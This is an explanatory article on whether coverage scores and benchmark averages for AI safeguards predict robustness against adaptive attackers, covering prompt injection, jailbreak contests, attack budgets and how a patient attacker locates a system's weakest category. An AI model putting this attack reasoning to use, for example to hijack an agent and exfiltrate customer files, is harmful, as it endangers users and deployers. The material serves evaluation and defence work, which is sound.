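# Do coverage scores for AI safeguards predict robustness against adaptive attackers?

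## What is a coverage score, and what would it mean for one to predict robustness?

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. For example, developers train models to refuse some requests, and they filter a model's inputs and outputs. Because there are many dangers, the people who build, audit and buy these systems usually work from a taxonomy, a list of hazards, attack techniques or controls sorted into categories. A coverage score is the share of items on such a list that the safeguards, or the tests of those safeguards, address. Robustness is a separate property that describes how well a system withstands a stated kind of attacker with a stated budget. Many readers of coverage scores would like to infer robustness from them.

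Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to read its staff's email and answer its customers. The vendor has a scorecard with 20 categories of attack, and the assistant passes 19 of them, or 95%. The company has a narrower concern, which is whether one determined outsider could, by trying repeatedly, get the assistant to send out a customer's file. Scores like the 95% do influence such decisions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a benchmark (a standard test used on many models), notes that benchmark scores shape procurement guidelines although people rarely check what the scores measure.

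Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports both a coverage score and a robustness result. For the first, Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and 96.34% of the responses gave no help with the harm. For the second, an automated attacker tried to take control of the model while it worked as a coding agent, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Both tests ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. The tests cover different dangers (a user who asks for harmful help, and an outsider who hijacks an agent), so the second result does not contradict the first. Still, a buyer who saw only the 96.34% could not infer from it that the attacker would succeed in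 13 scenarios.

### The attacks and how testers count them

A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model give help that it would normally refuse. A harmless example is a pupil finding an input that gets the full solution out of a homework tutor that should only give hints. In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually a third party, plants instructions in content that an AI agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker. Anthropic's example is an email that an agent has to summarize, which contains hidden instructions to pass on recent internal messages. The buyer's assistant faces both, since customers talk to it and strangers can email it.

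The usual measure of either attack is the attack success rate (ASR), a term with two easily confused meanings: the share of attempts that work, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works within a stated number of attempts. In the coding test, the same 8,000 attempts gave an attempt-level rate of 0.56% and a scenario-level rate of 32.5% (13 of 40). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because most published rates count the goals that an attacker reached, not the attacks that worked.

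It also matters whether the attack can change. A static attack stays the same whatever the target does. In one such test, Anthropic replays the same 1,130 attacks, which people found in a public competition, against each new model. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defense or the target's answers. Some tests fall in between. In the coding test, the attacker had practiced on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new one.

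The attack budget is the limit on the attempts, computing power, money or time an attacker may use. For example, it could be two hundred attempts per scenario or a week of a specialist's work.

### Four quantities behind one percentage

The vendor's claim that the assistant "passes" 19 of 20 categories could mean several things, at least three of which people call "coverage."

Control coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories that have at least one safeguard. An auditor can measure it from documents, without running any attacks. If a vendor has a filter for each of 19 categories out of 20, control coverage is 95%, even if half of the filters hardly work.

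Test coverage is the share of categories that an evaluation tests, so it describes the evaluation rather than the system. To measure it, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted 507 types of attack, most of them from research papers, into a grid. The four rows are possible attacker goals (harmful output, control of the system's tools, private information, a disrupted service), and the six columns are the layers of defense that an attack gets past. The researchers then checked which of the 24 cells public benchmarks test. A benchmark that tested four cells would have a test coverage of 17%, but a coarser or finer grid would change that number even if the benchmark stayed the same. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that other grids are possible. The score also depends on the rule for counting a category as covered. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks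 for AI Agents* (2026) separates benchmarks designed mainly to test a given risk from those that touch on it in passing, so whether a category is covered can depend on whether the second kind counts.

Technique coverage is the share of attack techniques with which an attacker succeeded at least once against a given system, so a higher value is worse for the defender. The measure comes from people who build attackers. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) use it to grade automated attackers on how many different ways they find to break a target, alongside attack success rate (ASR), which measures how often they break it. Their taxonomy has six classes, which divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and they report the share at each level, so one test run yields three values. A low value doesn't prove that a system is strong, because an attacker with a single technique that works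 in every scenario has an ASR of 100% but a technique coverage of only 5% on a list of 20 techniques. A technique may also have no successes because the attacker never tried it properly, not because the system resists it. Damianakis and Psounis's attacker stops at its first success in each scenario, and they note that this can understate what a longer run would find.

An average pass rate differs from all of these. It is an aggregate score, meaning one number or grade that combines results from many categories, usually by counting or averaging. For example, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, HELM Safety, a suite of five safety benchmarks, averages its five results into one score, which readers commonly take as a measure of how safe a model is. An average pass rate reflects only how the system behaved in the categories that were tested.

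The buyer's assistant could have all of the following results at once. The numbers are invented, and every row uses the same taxonomy of 20 attack techniques.

| Quantity | What the evaluator counts | Result for the assistant | Better for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control coverage | Categories with some safeguard in place | 19 of 20 (95%) | Higher |
| Test coverage | Categories that the evaluation exercises | 6 of 20 (30%) | Higher, but it describes the test |
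| Average pass rate | Static test attacks resisted, averaged over the 6 tested categories | 98% | Higher |
| Technique coverage | Techniques with at least one success for an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario | 14 of 20 (70%) | Lower |

The figures in the table are consistent. The vendor installed filters for nearly everything and tested less than a third of them against known attacks, with good results. A patient attacker then got through in 14 ways. A sales document could truthfully report the 95% or the 98%, but the buyer would learn little from either about the last row.

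### What "predict" can mean

The claim that a score predicts robustness can be fairly modest or very strong, and evidence for the modest version is not evidence for the strong one.

In the modest version of the claim, systems with higher scores are harder to break than systems with lower scores. The usual statistic for this is the rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient), which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from -1 to 1. It is 1 if the models are in the same order on a scorecard and in an attack test, -1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A score that got the order right would help a buyer choose among five vendors, but even the best of the five could be easy to break. The order could be perfect while an attacker breaks the best system in 80% of scenarios and the worst in 95%.

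A more ambitious claim is that attacks rarely succeed above some threshold score, say 95%. People treat a pass mark or a certificate this way. But an attacker may defeat a system that scores above the threshold, and a system that scores below it may resist attack. The first error is much worse for a buyer. The claim also has no definite meaning until someone specifies what success rate counts as "rarely".

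The strongest claim is that the score forecasts the actual attack success rate. Read naively, a 95% pass rate means that 5% of attacks will get through, but this holds only if the attacks in the test resemble later ones in kind and number. Even a measured attack success rate may not carry over to real use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. Tests could overstate or understate the real rate. Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the deployment they face and risk detection with each attempt. But real attackers may also have methods that no tester thought of.

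A coverage score that accurately forecast attackers' success rates would also rank systems by robustness and identify thresholds, but a score could rank systems correctly without forecasting success rates or identifying thresholds.

All three claims assert predictive validity, which is the degree to which a score agrees with a later or independent outcome that people use it to forecast. An entrance exam has predictive validity if students with better marks later do better in their courses. For a coverage score, the outcome might be the result of a separate adaptive attack or a record of real break-ins. If the same prompts produce both the score and the outcome, the two aren't independent, and their agreement is no evidence of predictive validity.

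Construct validity and convergent validity cannot substitute for predictive validity. Construct validity, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains it, concerns whether a score is a defensible proxy for what we care about. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of construct validity with a deliberately silly example, in which a tester defines unsafe behavior as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and can then measure it very precisely. Convergent validity is the agreement between measures that are supposed to capture the same thing, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines across 56 benchmarks. Two safety scorecards may agree closely and still both be poor guides to what an attacker can do.

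The measured attack success rate (ASR) can also be wrong. In most jailbreak tests, a person or, more often, another model judges whether each attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers truly break half of the time, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. A coverage score that correctly rated the systems as equally robust would therefore appear to predict robustness poorly.

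### Why robustness has no value without an attacker

All of this assumes that there is a robustness figure to predict. No such figure exists until somebody describes the attacker, and the definition makes this plain. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst that an attacker can do to a model *f* on an input *x* as

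δ\*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x)

where *d* is the distance between two outputs and *C(x)* is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use. Leave out *C(x)* and there is nothing to take the maximum over. Make it unlimited and the answer is usually useless, because an attacker without constraints can typically get past any defense, and then every system comes out the same. (Schwinn and colleagues add that language models were an odd exception in early 2025, when automated attacks often failed without a lot of human effort even with no limits set. They blame the weakness of the attacks.)

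The description includes the attacker's access. The standard scale runs from white-box, where the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defenses, through gray-box and black-box to no-box, where the attacker has neither knowledge nor direct access. For the buyer's assistant, a stranger who can only send an email has little access. A customer who can chat with the assistant and read its replies has more, and a former contractor with a copy of the filters has more still. Researchers have traditionally preferred to test with white-box access because it allows the strongest attacks and because a defense that depends on secrecy fails when the secret gets out.

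The other part is the budget, the number of attempts the attacker makes. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100, and 98% for 392, the number of attempts in one of the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues analyze. The same system is therefore 99% robust against one attempt but only 2% robust against 392.

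Some real scenarios are easier to break than others, so the result at one attempt budget can't safely be calculated from the result at another. If the 0.56% success rate per attempt in Anthropic's coding test had applied evenly to all 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 27. The attacker broke 13, so its successes must have been concentrated in those scenarios, and only a test at the full budget could have revealed that. The result also depends on which safeguards are in place. When Anthropic added one that inspects what the agent reads before the agent acts on it, the number of broken scenarios fell from 13 to 4.

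For these reasons, some researchers no longer use a single number. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a study of image classifiers, treats robustness as a function of how much the attacker may change the image, and plots it as a curve. For language models, the natural equivalent is to plot robustness against the number of attempts. Not all developers publish enough results to draw this curve. In a comparison from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results at several attempt counts for Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5.

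Damianakis and Psounis describe their attacker in full. It can place text where the agent will read it, but it has no access to the model's weights or system prompt and isn't told which defenses are in place. It knows the user's task, and after each attempt it learns whether the attack worked and sees what the agent visibly did. In the main configuration, it gets at most 529 attempts per scenario. They state that the resulting success rates do not estimate the risk in real use or limit what a different attacker could achieve. The buyer's question needs the same level of detail before any score can help answer it: in what share of realistic scenarios could an outsider who can email the assistant, but cannot see its replies or its filters, obtain a customer's file within 200 attempts?

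## How are safeguard scores, indexes and checklists put together?

A figure like the vendor's 95% depends on several decisions. Someone chose the categories, picked test items to represent each one, defined a pass and set each category's weight. If the result is a letter grade, someone also set the cutoffs between grades. Changing any of these decisions can change the result even if the assistant stays the same.

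### From many results to one figure

A hazard missing from the taxonomy can't lower the score. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) covers six risk categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. An assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email could do very well on all six. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) covers ten domains, and the mean scores of the 20 commercial models ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Comparing one of those means with a HELM Safety score would make little sense, because they are averages over different categories.

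The next step is to choose the test items. FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale Labs, has 1,010 expert-written prompts, an average of about a hundred for each of its ten subcategories of danger. If a model resists 95 out of a hundred prompts, sampling error alone leaves a margin of roughly four percentage points either way. That margin is optimistic because it assumes the prompts are a random sample of what attackers will send. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, instead picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations between people and AI systems, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Such requests are more realistic, but most people who type a dangerous request are probably not determined attackers.

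Arena's test also shows how the pass rule affects a score. Arena put each request five times to each of 15 models whose weights anyone can download. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. If a request counts as failed whenever the model complied in any of its five runs, the average rises to 28.8%. The same runs therefore support a pass rate of either 85% or 71%, depending on the rule. For the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the two pass rates are 56% and 32%. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before finally refusing. A judge who read only the final answer would have passed those cases.

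Most makers then take an average. In the index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, GPT-5.5 has an overall score of 76, the unweighted average of its three component scores, 59, 100 and 68. An A starts at 80, a B at 65 and a C at 50, so the model gets a B, although the 59 alone would be a C. Scales also differ in direction. The Center for AI Safety averages six tests into its Risk Index, where a lower number is safer, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

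When tests overlap, weighting them equally favors whatever the overlapping tests measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, analyzes eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and warns that benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. If four of six equally weighted tests mostly measure how readily a model refuses, refusal makes up about two thirds of the score.

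Some makers of safeguard scores avoid the ordinary average. HiveTrace, which rates filters, uses the harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to low values, so that high results on easy test sets cannot make up for a poor result elsewhere. For results of 95%, 95% and 40%, the ordinary average is 77% and the harmonic mean is 65%. The harmonic mean is still well above the lowest result, so it only partly solves the problem.

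Grade bands also need a reference point, which may be another model. The industry consortium MLCommons sets four of its five grades, including "Good", relative to a reference model. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, which requires that fewer than 0.1% of a model's responses violate the standard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states that its prompts are artificial, that it does not test sustained interactions, and that its results carry substantial uncertainty.

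### The same benchmarks, from 17% to 83%

The denominator of a coverage figure is the number of categories on the list, and it can change the figure more than anything else. The audit by Iyer and colleagues, which uses a grid of four attacker goals and six layers of defense, is detailed enough to show how.

The researchers started with 932 papers from a public database of attacks on language models. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks from them. Many were the same attack under different names (one had 29 names), and merging the duplicates left 2,521. The researchers sorted these into a taxonomy of 507 types. Of these types, 106 appear in none of the papers. The researchers added them from the wider security literature and from reasoning about possible threats, so about a fifth of the list reflects their judgment of what else could happen. They then assigned each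 type to one of the 24 cells.

To see which cells have tests, they read the documentation of three public benchmarks. HarmBench, with 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviors, covers four cells, all in the row for harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents that come across planted instructions, both cover the same two cells. In those cells, the attacker gets past the boundary between trusted instructions and outside data, either to control the system's tools or to steal information. Together, the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Three more benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) covered no additional cells. None of the six tests attacks that disrupt the service or work on the model's internal computations.

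The sorting held up fairly well when Iyer and colleagues checked it, though better for rows than for single cells:

- Human reviewers judged 92.0% of 200 automated classifications correct.
- When two people classified the same 115 attacks, they chose the same cell for 86.1%. On the exact attack type, their agreement after correction for chance was 0.70, where 1 is perfect.
- A different AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the original sorting on the row for 94.5% of 200 attacks, but on the cell for only 80.5%.
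- In a spot check of the extraction step, all 76 attacks that Gemini had listed were real, and it had missed nine.

The collection contained eight of the 26 relevant attack papers in another survey's reference list, although it included the techniques from the other 18 through later papers that cite them. The cell for stealing information through planted instructions counts as covered because InjecAgent and AgentDojo test it, yet the researchers placed none of their 507 attack types in it. They treat this as a gap in the literature, but it looks more like a result of the sorting rules, since InjecAgent alone has 32 data-theft attacks.

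That cell is the one the company with the email assistant cares about. The 25% is nearly irrelevant to this buyer, because there are public tests for the risk it is worried about.

Regrouping the grid changes the percentage a lot, as the following table shows. Iyer and colleagues report 6 of 24, 4 of 24 and, when grouped by attack type, about 80%. The other rows are calculated from their published grid, and the two splits are hypothetical.

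| How one counts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with any test | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Cells with a thorough test | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Attacker goals only (all six columns merged) | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Defense layers only (all four rows merged) | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Harmful-output row split in two, with HarmBench testing both halves equally | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| Planted-instructions column split in two, with tests for only one half | 6 of 28 | 21% |
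| Attack types that fall in cells with any test | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Attack types that fall in cells with a thorough test | 278 of 507 | 55% |

Splitting a row or column can raise or lower the coverage percentage, although Iyer and colleagues argue that it can only lower it. The percentage falls if the benchmarks test only one of the two halves, but it can rise if they test both, as with the harmful-output row. Merging doesn't always raise the percentage. Combining the columns for refusal training and input filters, for example, would leave it at 25% (5 of 20).

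They also reject the 80% figure because it confuses what researchers like to study with what is dangerous. Three quarters of the attack types aim at harmful output, which is also where most of the tests are. The objection is reasonable, but every count implies some weighting, and counting cells assumes that all 24 matter equally, including five that contain no attack type. The gaps in tests for service disruption and model internals remain however the cells are grouped, because a coarser grid can hide them but doesn't add the missing tests.

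### An index of model behavior

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026, with a chart that shows 26 of 56 models. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists the index's five components. Four are the company's own versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is a new test of whether a model's refusals hold under common attack techniques.

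A model that refused everything would get full marks on harmful requests but be useless, so the company also sends harmless requests from the same areas and counts how many the model answers. FORTRESS already does this, pairing each harmful prompt with a matching harmless one. The final score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the refusal rate.

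How much greater matters a lot. Imagine a strict model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, and a helpful model that refuses 90% and answers 95%. The weights here are invented, and the mean is an ordinary weighted average:

| Weight on refusals | Strict model | Helpful model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.5 | 92.5 |
| 75% | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| 90% | 95.1 | 90.5 |

The helpful model scores higher until refusals carry about 80% of the weight, even though it complies with ten times as many harmful requests. That trade-off may suit someone choosing a general assistant. But someone who wants to know about attackers would learn more from the refusal rate alone, because the half of the score based on harmless requests is irrelevant to that question.

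The index is deliberately narrow. Artificial Analysis began with harms that nearly everyone condemns and left out those that depend on judgment, such as bias, or on context, such as privacy. With partners including NVIDIA and Microsoft, it also published a taxonomy of five risk areas, with 15 types of risk as examples. At launch, the index covers four of the 15: offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. That is 27% of the examples, or 40% of the areas if one covered example is enough to count an area as covered. The two examples closest to the buyer's worry, malicious tool calls and the disclosure of personal data, are listed for future versions.

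The test conditions also differ between models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models locally, without separate safety classifiers. It aims to imitate what a motivated person could do with each model, and anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But the score doesn't describe the system a business has when it runs an open-weight model behind its own filter.

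### A company report card

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of models. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades for the domains in their field, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get each company's domain scores, then averaged the six domain scores to get its overall grade.

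| Domain | Indicators | What they mostly record |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Whether and how a company tests for dangerous abilities, admits outside testers and pays for reports of flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Four sets of benchmark results; fine-tuning protections, watermarking and privacy; incidents; military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The content of published safety policies |
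| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy, internal monitoring, the company's own research and its support for outside research |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing policies and the record on whistleblowing |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosures, signed commitments and public positions |

Only four of the 37 indicators are test results: Stanford's HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks. Some of the others are promises, such as signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and one records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Others concern actual practices. The Risk Assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, but the experts grade how thorough the testing was, and a company could test thoroughly and find that its model breaks easily.

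The test results have little influence on the overall grade. They all fall in one domain, which makes up a sixth of the total. If experts weigh that domain's nine indicators equally, the four benchmark indicators determine about 7% of the overall grade, or at most 17% if experts ignore the other five. The results are also averaged several times. HarmBench, for example, is one of five benchmarks averaged into a HELM Safety score, which informs each expert's judgment of the domain. The experts' scores are then averaged, the domain scores are averaged in turn, and the result is converted to a letter.

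Letter grades can make small differences in score look larger. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, with a score of 2.28. A C+ corresponds to 2.3, and the published grades fit a rule that a company must reach a letter's value to receive it, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Google DeepMind also received a C, with a score of 2.01.

The institute acknowledges much of this. It relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and regards benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture" of harm. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the approach penalizes open models, since the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Axios, 2026). Mistral has a point about robustness, because a grade for the developer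 leaves out safeguards that a customer installs. Its objection is weaker against the grade as a whole, because a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, as the institute urges Mistral to do.

### Checklists

A checklist requires no test results. OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, publishes a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition puts prompt injection first and gives a description, example scenarios and suggested countermeasures for each risk. A team using the list would note whether each risk applies and what the team has done about it. MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organization MITRE, catalogs techniques that attackers use against AI systems and is modeled on MITRE's older ATT&CK catalog for corporate networks. Users mark the techniques for which they have a defense or a way to detect them. The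 American standards agency NIST published a profile for generative AI in 2024 that lists twelve risks and many suggested actions, and users record which actions they have taken.

In each case the record shows only control coverage. None of the three documents sets a pass mark or gives a formula for converting ticked items into a measure of resistance. NIST describes its profile as voluntary guidance, and OWASP's entry on prompt injection says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. If a vendor advertises "90% coverage" of one of these lists, the vendor calculated that percentage itself.

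A checklist can, however, account for the attacker. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms that governments and cloud providers could use to monitor and control the use of AI models. For fifteen of them, the underlying technology is already in commercial use at a major provider, so a simple checklist would give a score of 75%. Ansari then assessed which attackers the mechanisms would work against. The readiness ratings hold if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability, but none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to evade the controls.

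These are regulatory tools, so the numbers don't apply to a chatbot's filters. The ratings are also largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and gave the same readiness rating for five. But a team using the OWASP list could borrow the method with little effort by writing next to each safeguard which kind of attacker it is supposed to stop.

### Why makers aggregate anyway

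The people who build these scores know most of the objections to them, but build them mainly so that models can be compared. If each developer picks its own tests, outsiders can't compare the results. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used in evaluations of leading models by March 2024. For HELM Safety, they ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models. CAIS also runs the same tests on every model itself. The quality of the tests still limits what these comparisons can show.

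Static tests are also easy to repeat. Contreras describes a platform that turns a written safety policy into test prompts and has an AI model score the answers, so running the same prompts on another model takes little extra work. Arena ran 735 requests five times on each of 15 models, which comes to about 55,000 responses, far more than people could judge by hand. An adaptive attack is harder to reuse because the attacker has to start again on each new target. This is a good reason to run static tests often, but not to substitute them for adaptive attacks.

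The company report card is mainly meant to hold companies publicly accountable. The Future of Life Institute wants an outside assessment to compare with companies' claims about themselves, and it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow a company from one edition to the next. Journalists and legislators can also use a letter grade without reading the evidence behind it. Leaderboards that measure attacks directly are also meant to provide an outside check. The one in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to break them.

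The last reason is to expose neglected categories. Coverage figures are reliable for this purpose, because an empty row in a grid shows that no tests exist for that category. Iyer and colleagues found the service-disruption row empty in all six benchmarks, so a developer could have passed every test without learning whether its own service would stay up under attack. They cite one such attack in which five requests a minute cut a model's throughput to 1% of its capacity.

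## Why can a system with a high average score still be easy to break?

A system with a high average score can still fail in one category, and an attacker who is free to choose needs only one. Suppose the vendor's 95% is an average pass rate over 20 equally weighted categories. The assistant could get that score by resisting 95% of the attacks in each category, or by resisting every attack in 19 categories and none in the twentieth. If the twentieth category is the theft of customer files by email, the assistant would resist none of the attacks this buyer cares about.

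A system can have a high average score and still fail often in one category. With *n* equally weighted categories and an average pass rate of *m*, the weakest category's pass rate can be as low as 1 − n(1 − m), or zero if that number is negative. An average of 95% allows one category at 50% if there are ten categories, and one at zero if there are 20. A longer list looks more thorough, but it lets the weakest category fall lower for the same average.

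An average score is better evidence that a system is weak than that it is strong, because the system's weakest category can't score above the average. A system that averages 60% must have at least one category in which it resists 60% of attacks or fewer.

### The weakest category may not be in the test

Damianakis and Psounis state a related problem as an inequality. They write *R_c(f)* for how well system *f* survives an attacker who does their best but uses only attacks from class *c*. If *C* is the set of all classes and *S* is the set that an evaluation tests, then

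min R_c(f) over c in S ≥ min R_c(f) over c in C

The weakest result among the tested classes can't be lower than the weakest result overall, because adding classes can lower the minimum but never raise it. An evaluation that skips some classes therefore overstates robustness unless it tests the weakest one.

Since an average is never below the minimum of the same numbers, the inequality extends to the left:

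average over S ≥ min over S ≥ min over C

A buyer can address the gap between the average and the tested minimum by asking the vendor for results by category. No calculation can close the gap left by untested classes, because there are no results for them. Static tests add a further gap because they use a fixed set of prompts, while *R_c(f)* is defined for an attacker who does their best within each class.

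Even the minimum score across all attack classes can overstate robustness. Suppose attacks from one class break 40% of scenarios and attacks from another class break a different 40%. Each class alone leaves 60% of scenarios unbroken, so the minimum score is 60%, but an attacker who uses both classes leaves only 20% unbroken.

The agent benchmarks that researchers usually use to evaluate prompt injection defenses contain attacks from only two to four of Damianakis and Psounis's six classes. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a companion paper on the taxonomy, compared such benchmarks with the records of LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant and could adapt to its defenses. The contestants favored the classes that the benchmarks underrepresent. Damianakis and Psounis also say that new attacks could refute their hypothesis that the six classes are complete,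 so the right side of the inequality is never fully known.

### Two systems and a patient attacker

Two hypothetical systems are each tested in ten categories. System A blocks 95% of attempts in every category. System B blocks every attempt in nine categories and 60% of attempts in the tenth. B has the higher average, 96% against 95%, so a buyer comparing only the averages would choose B. But an attacker who knows B's weak category has a 40% chance of succeeding there on the first attempt, compared with 5% in any category of A.

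Repeated attempts raise the chance that an attacker breaks either system at least once. The table uses the earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, to calculate this chance for an attacker on A, an attacker on B who knows the weak category, and an attacker on B who picks a category at random each time.

| Attempts | System A, any category | System B, weak category known | System B, random category |
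|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 23% | 92% | 18% |
| 20 | 64% | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 100 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 98% |

An average pass rate measures how well a system resists an attacker who chooses categories at random, in proportion to their weights. B is slightly stronger than A against this attacker, as the averages suggest, but A is stronger against an attacker who knows which categories to target.

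An attacker can find B's weak category in fairly few attempts. Trying B's ten categories in turn, over and over, takes about 20 attempts on average to get a first success, which must be in the weak category because the other nine never fail. The attacker can then target that category in every other copy of B, with a 40% chance of success per attempt. A first success against A doesn't help the attacker choose a category, since all of A's categories are equally strong. A's even profile protects it in this way, although the protection is nearly gone after 100 attempts.

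An attacker who can make many attempts can break a model that resists most of them. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised, You'd Never Know* describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model was hijacked at least once. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts at the lower rate and about eight at the higher. That difference matters much less to an attacker who uses a script than to one who types each attempt by hand.

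A larger contest had a similar outcome. According to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, participants made more than two million attempts in a month and caused about 60,000 policy violations. Roughly 3% of attempts succeeded, but the participants broke every agent. Attacks that worked on one model also worked on others 15% to 50% of the time, so an attacker may have a good guess about the weak category before making any attempts.

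### When attempts are not independent

The 99.4% for System A assumes that every attempt has the same independent 5% chance of success, which is rarely true of real attempts. A 5% success rate could mean that every scenario is broken in one attempt out of 20, or that one scenario in 20 is broken every time and the other 19 never are. Testing each scenario once can't distinguish these cases, because both produce a rate of 5%. After 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker has broken nearly all the scenarios in the first case but still only 5% in the second.

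Most systems are probably somewhere in between. For Anthropic's coding test, the formula predicted about twice as many broken scenarios as the attacker achieved, and the error can be far larger. In one of Damianakis and Psounis's own experiments, a fixed first attempt broke 4 of 97 scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5. Allowing up to 529 attempts per scenario raised the total only to 6, while the formula would predict all 97.

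This is only limited comfort to a defender, because an attacker who can choose the scenario as well as the method will pick the one in 20 that always breaks. With the buyer's assistant, the attacker might try a different customer's file or wait for a different employee to ask for a summary.

Learning has the opposite effect, raising the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to the next attempt's chance. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 90%, compared with 18% for 20 independent attempts at 1% each. A static test can't measure this effect because its attacks don't change in response to earlier failures.

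### Gemini 3.8 Flash and the limits of a general attack

Damianakis and Psounis illustrate their inequality with results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An adaptive attacker could use any technique and had 150 attempts per scenario. The model withstood the attacks in 60% of the scenarios. On the same scenarios, it did so in only 36% when the attacker used a single technique.

The general attacker may have done worse because it had to divide its attempts among many techniques and could give up on the best one too early. With perfect judgment, it should have done at least as well, since it could have used the same technique as the specialized attacker. Damianakis and Psounis similarly conclude that a general search does not exhaust any one technique. They report the 150-attempt budget only for the general attacker, though, so a larger budget for the specialized one could explain part of the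 difference.

The 60% came from an adaptive test, which makes the example more worrying than a failure of a static benchmark would be. Someone who read that figure as the model's robustness would have been off by at least 24 percentage points. Damianakis and Psounis take both figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a later model. That report discusses misuse safeguards in separate sections for coverage evaluations and adversarial robustness, so Google also distinguishes between the two.

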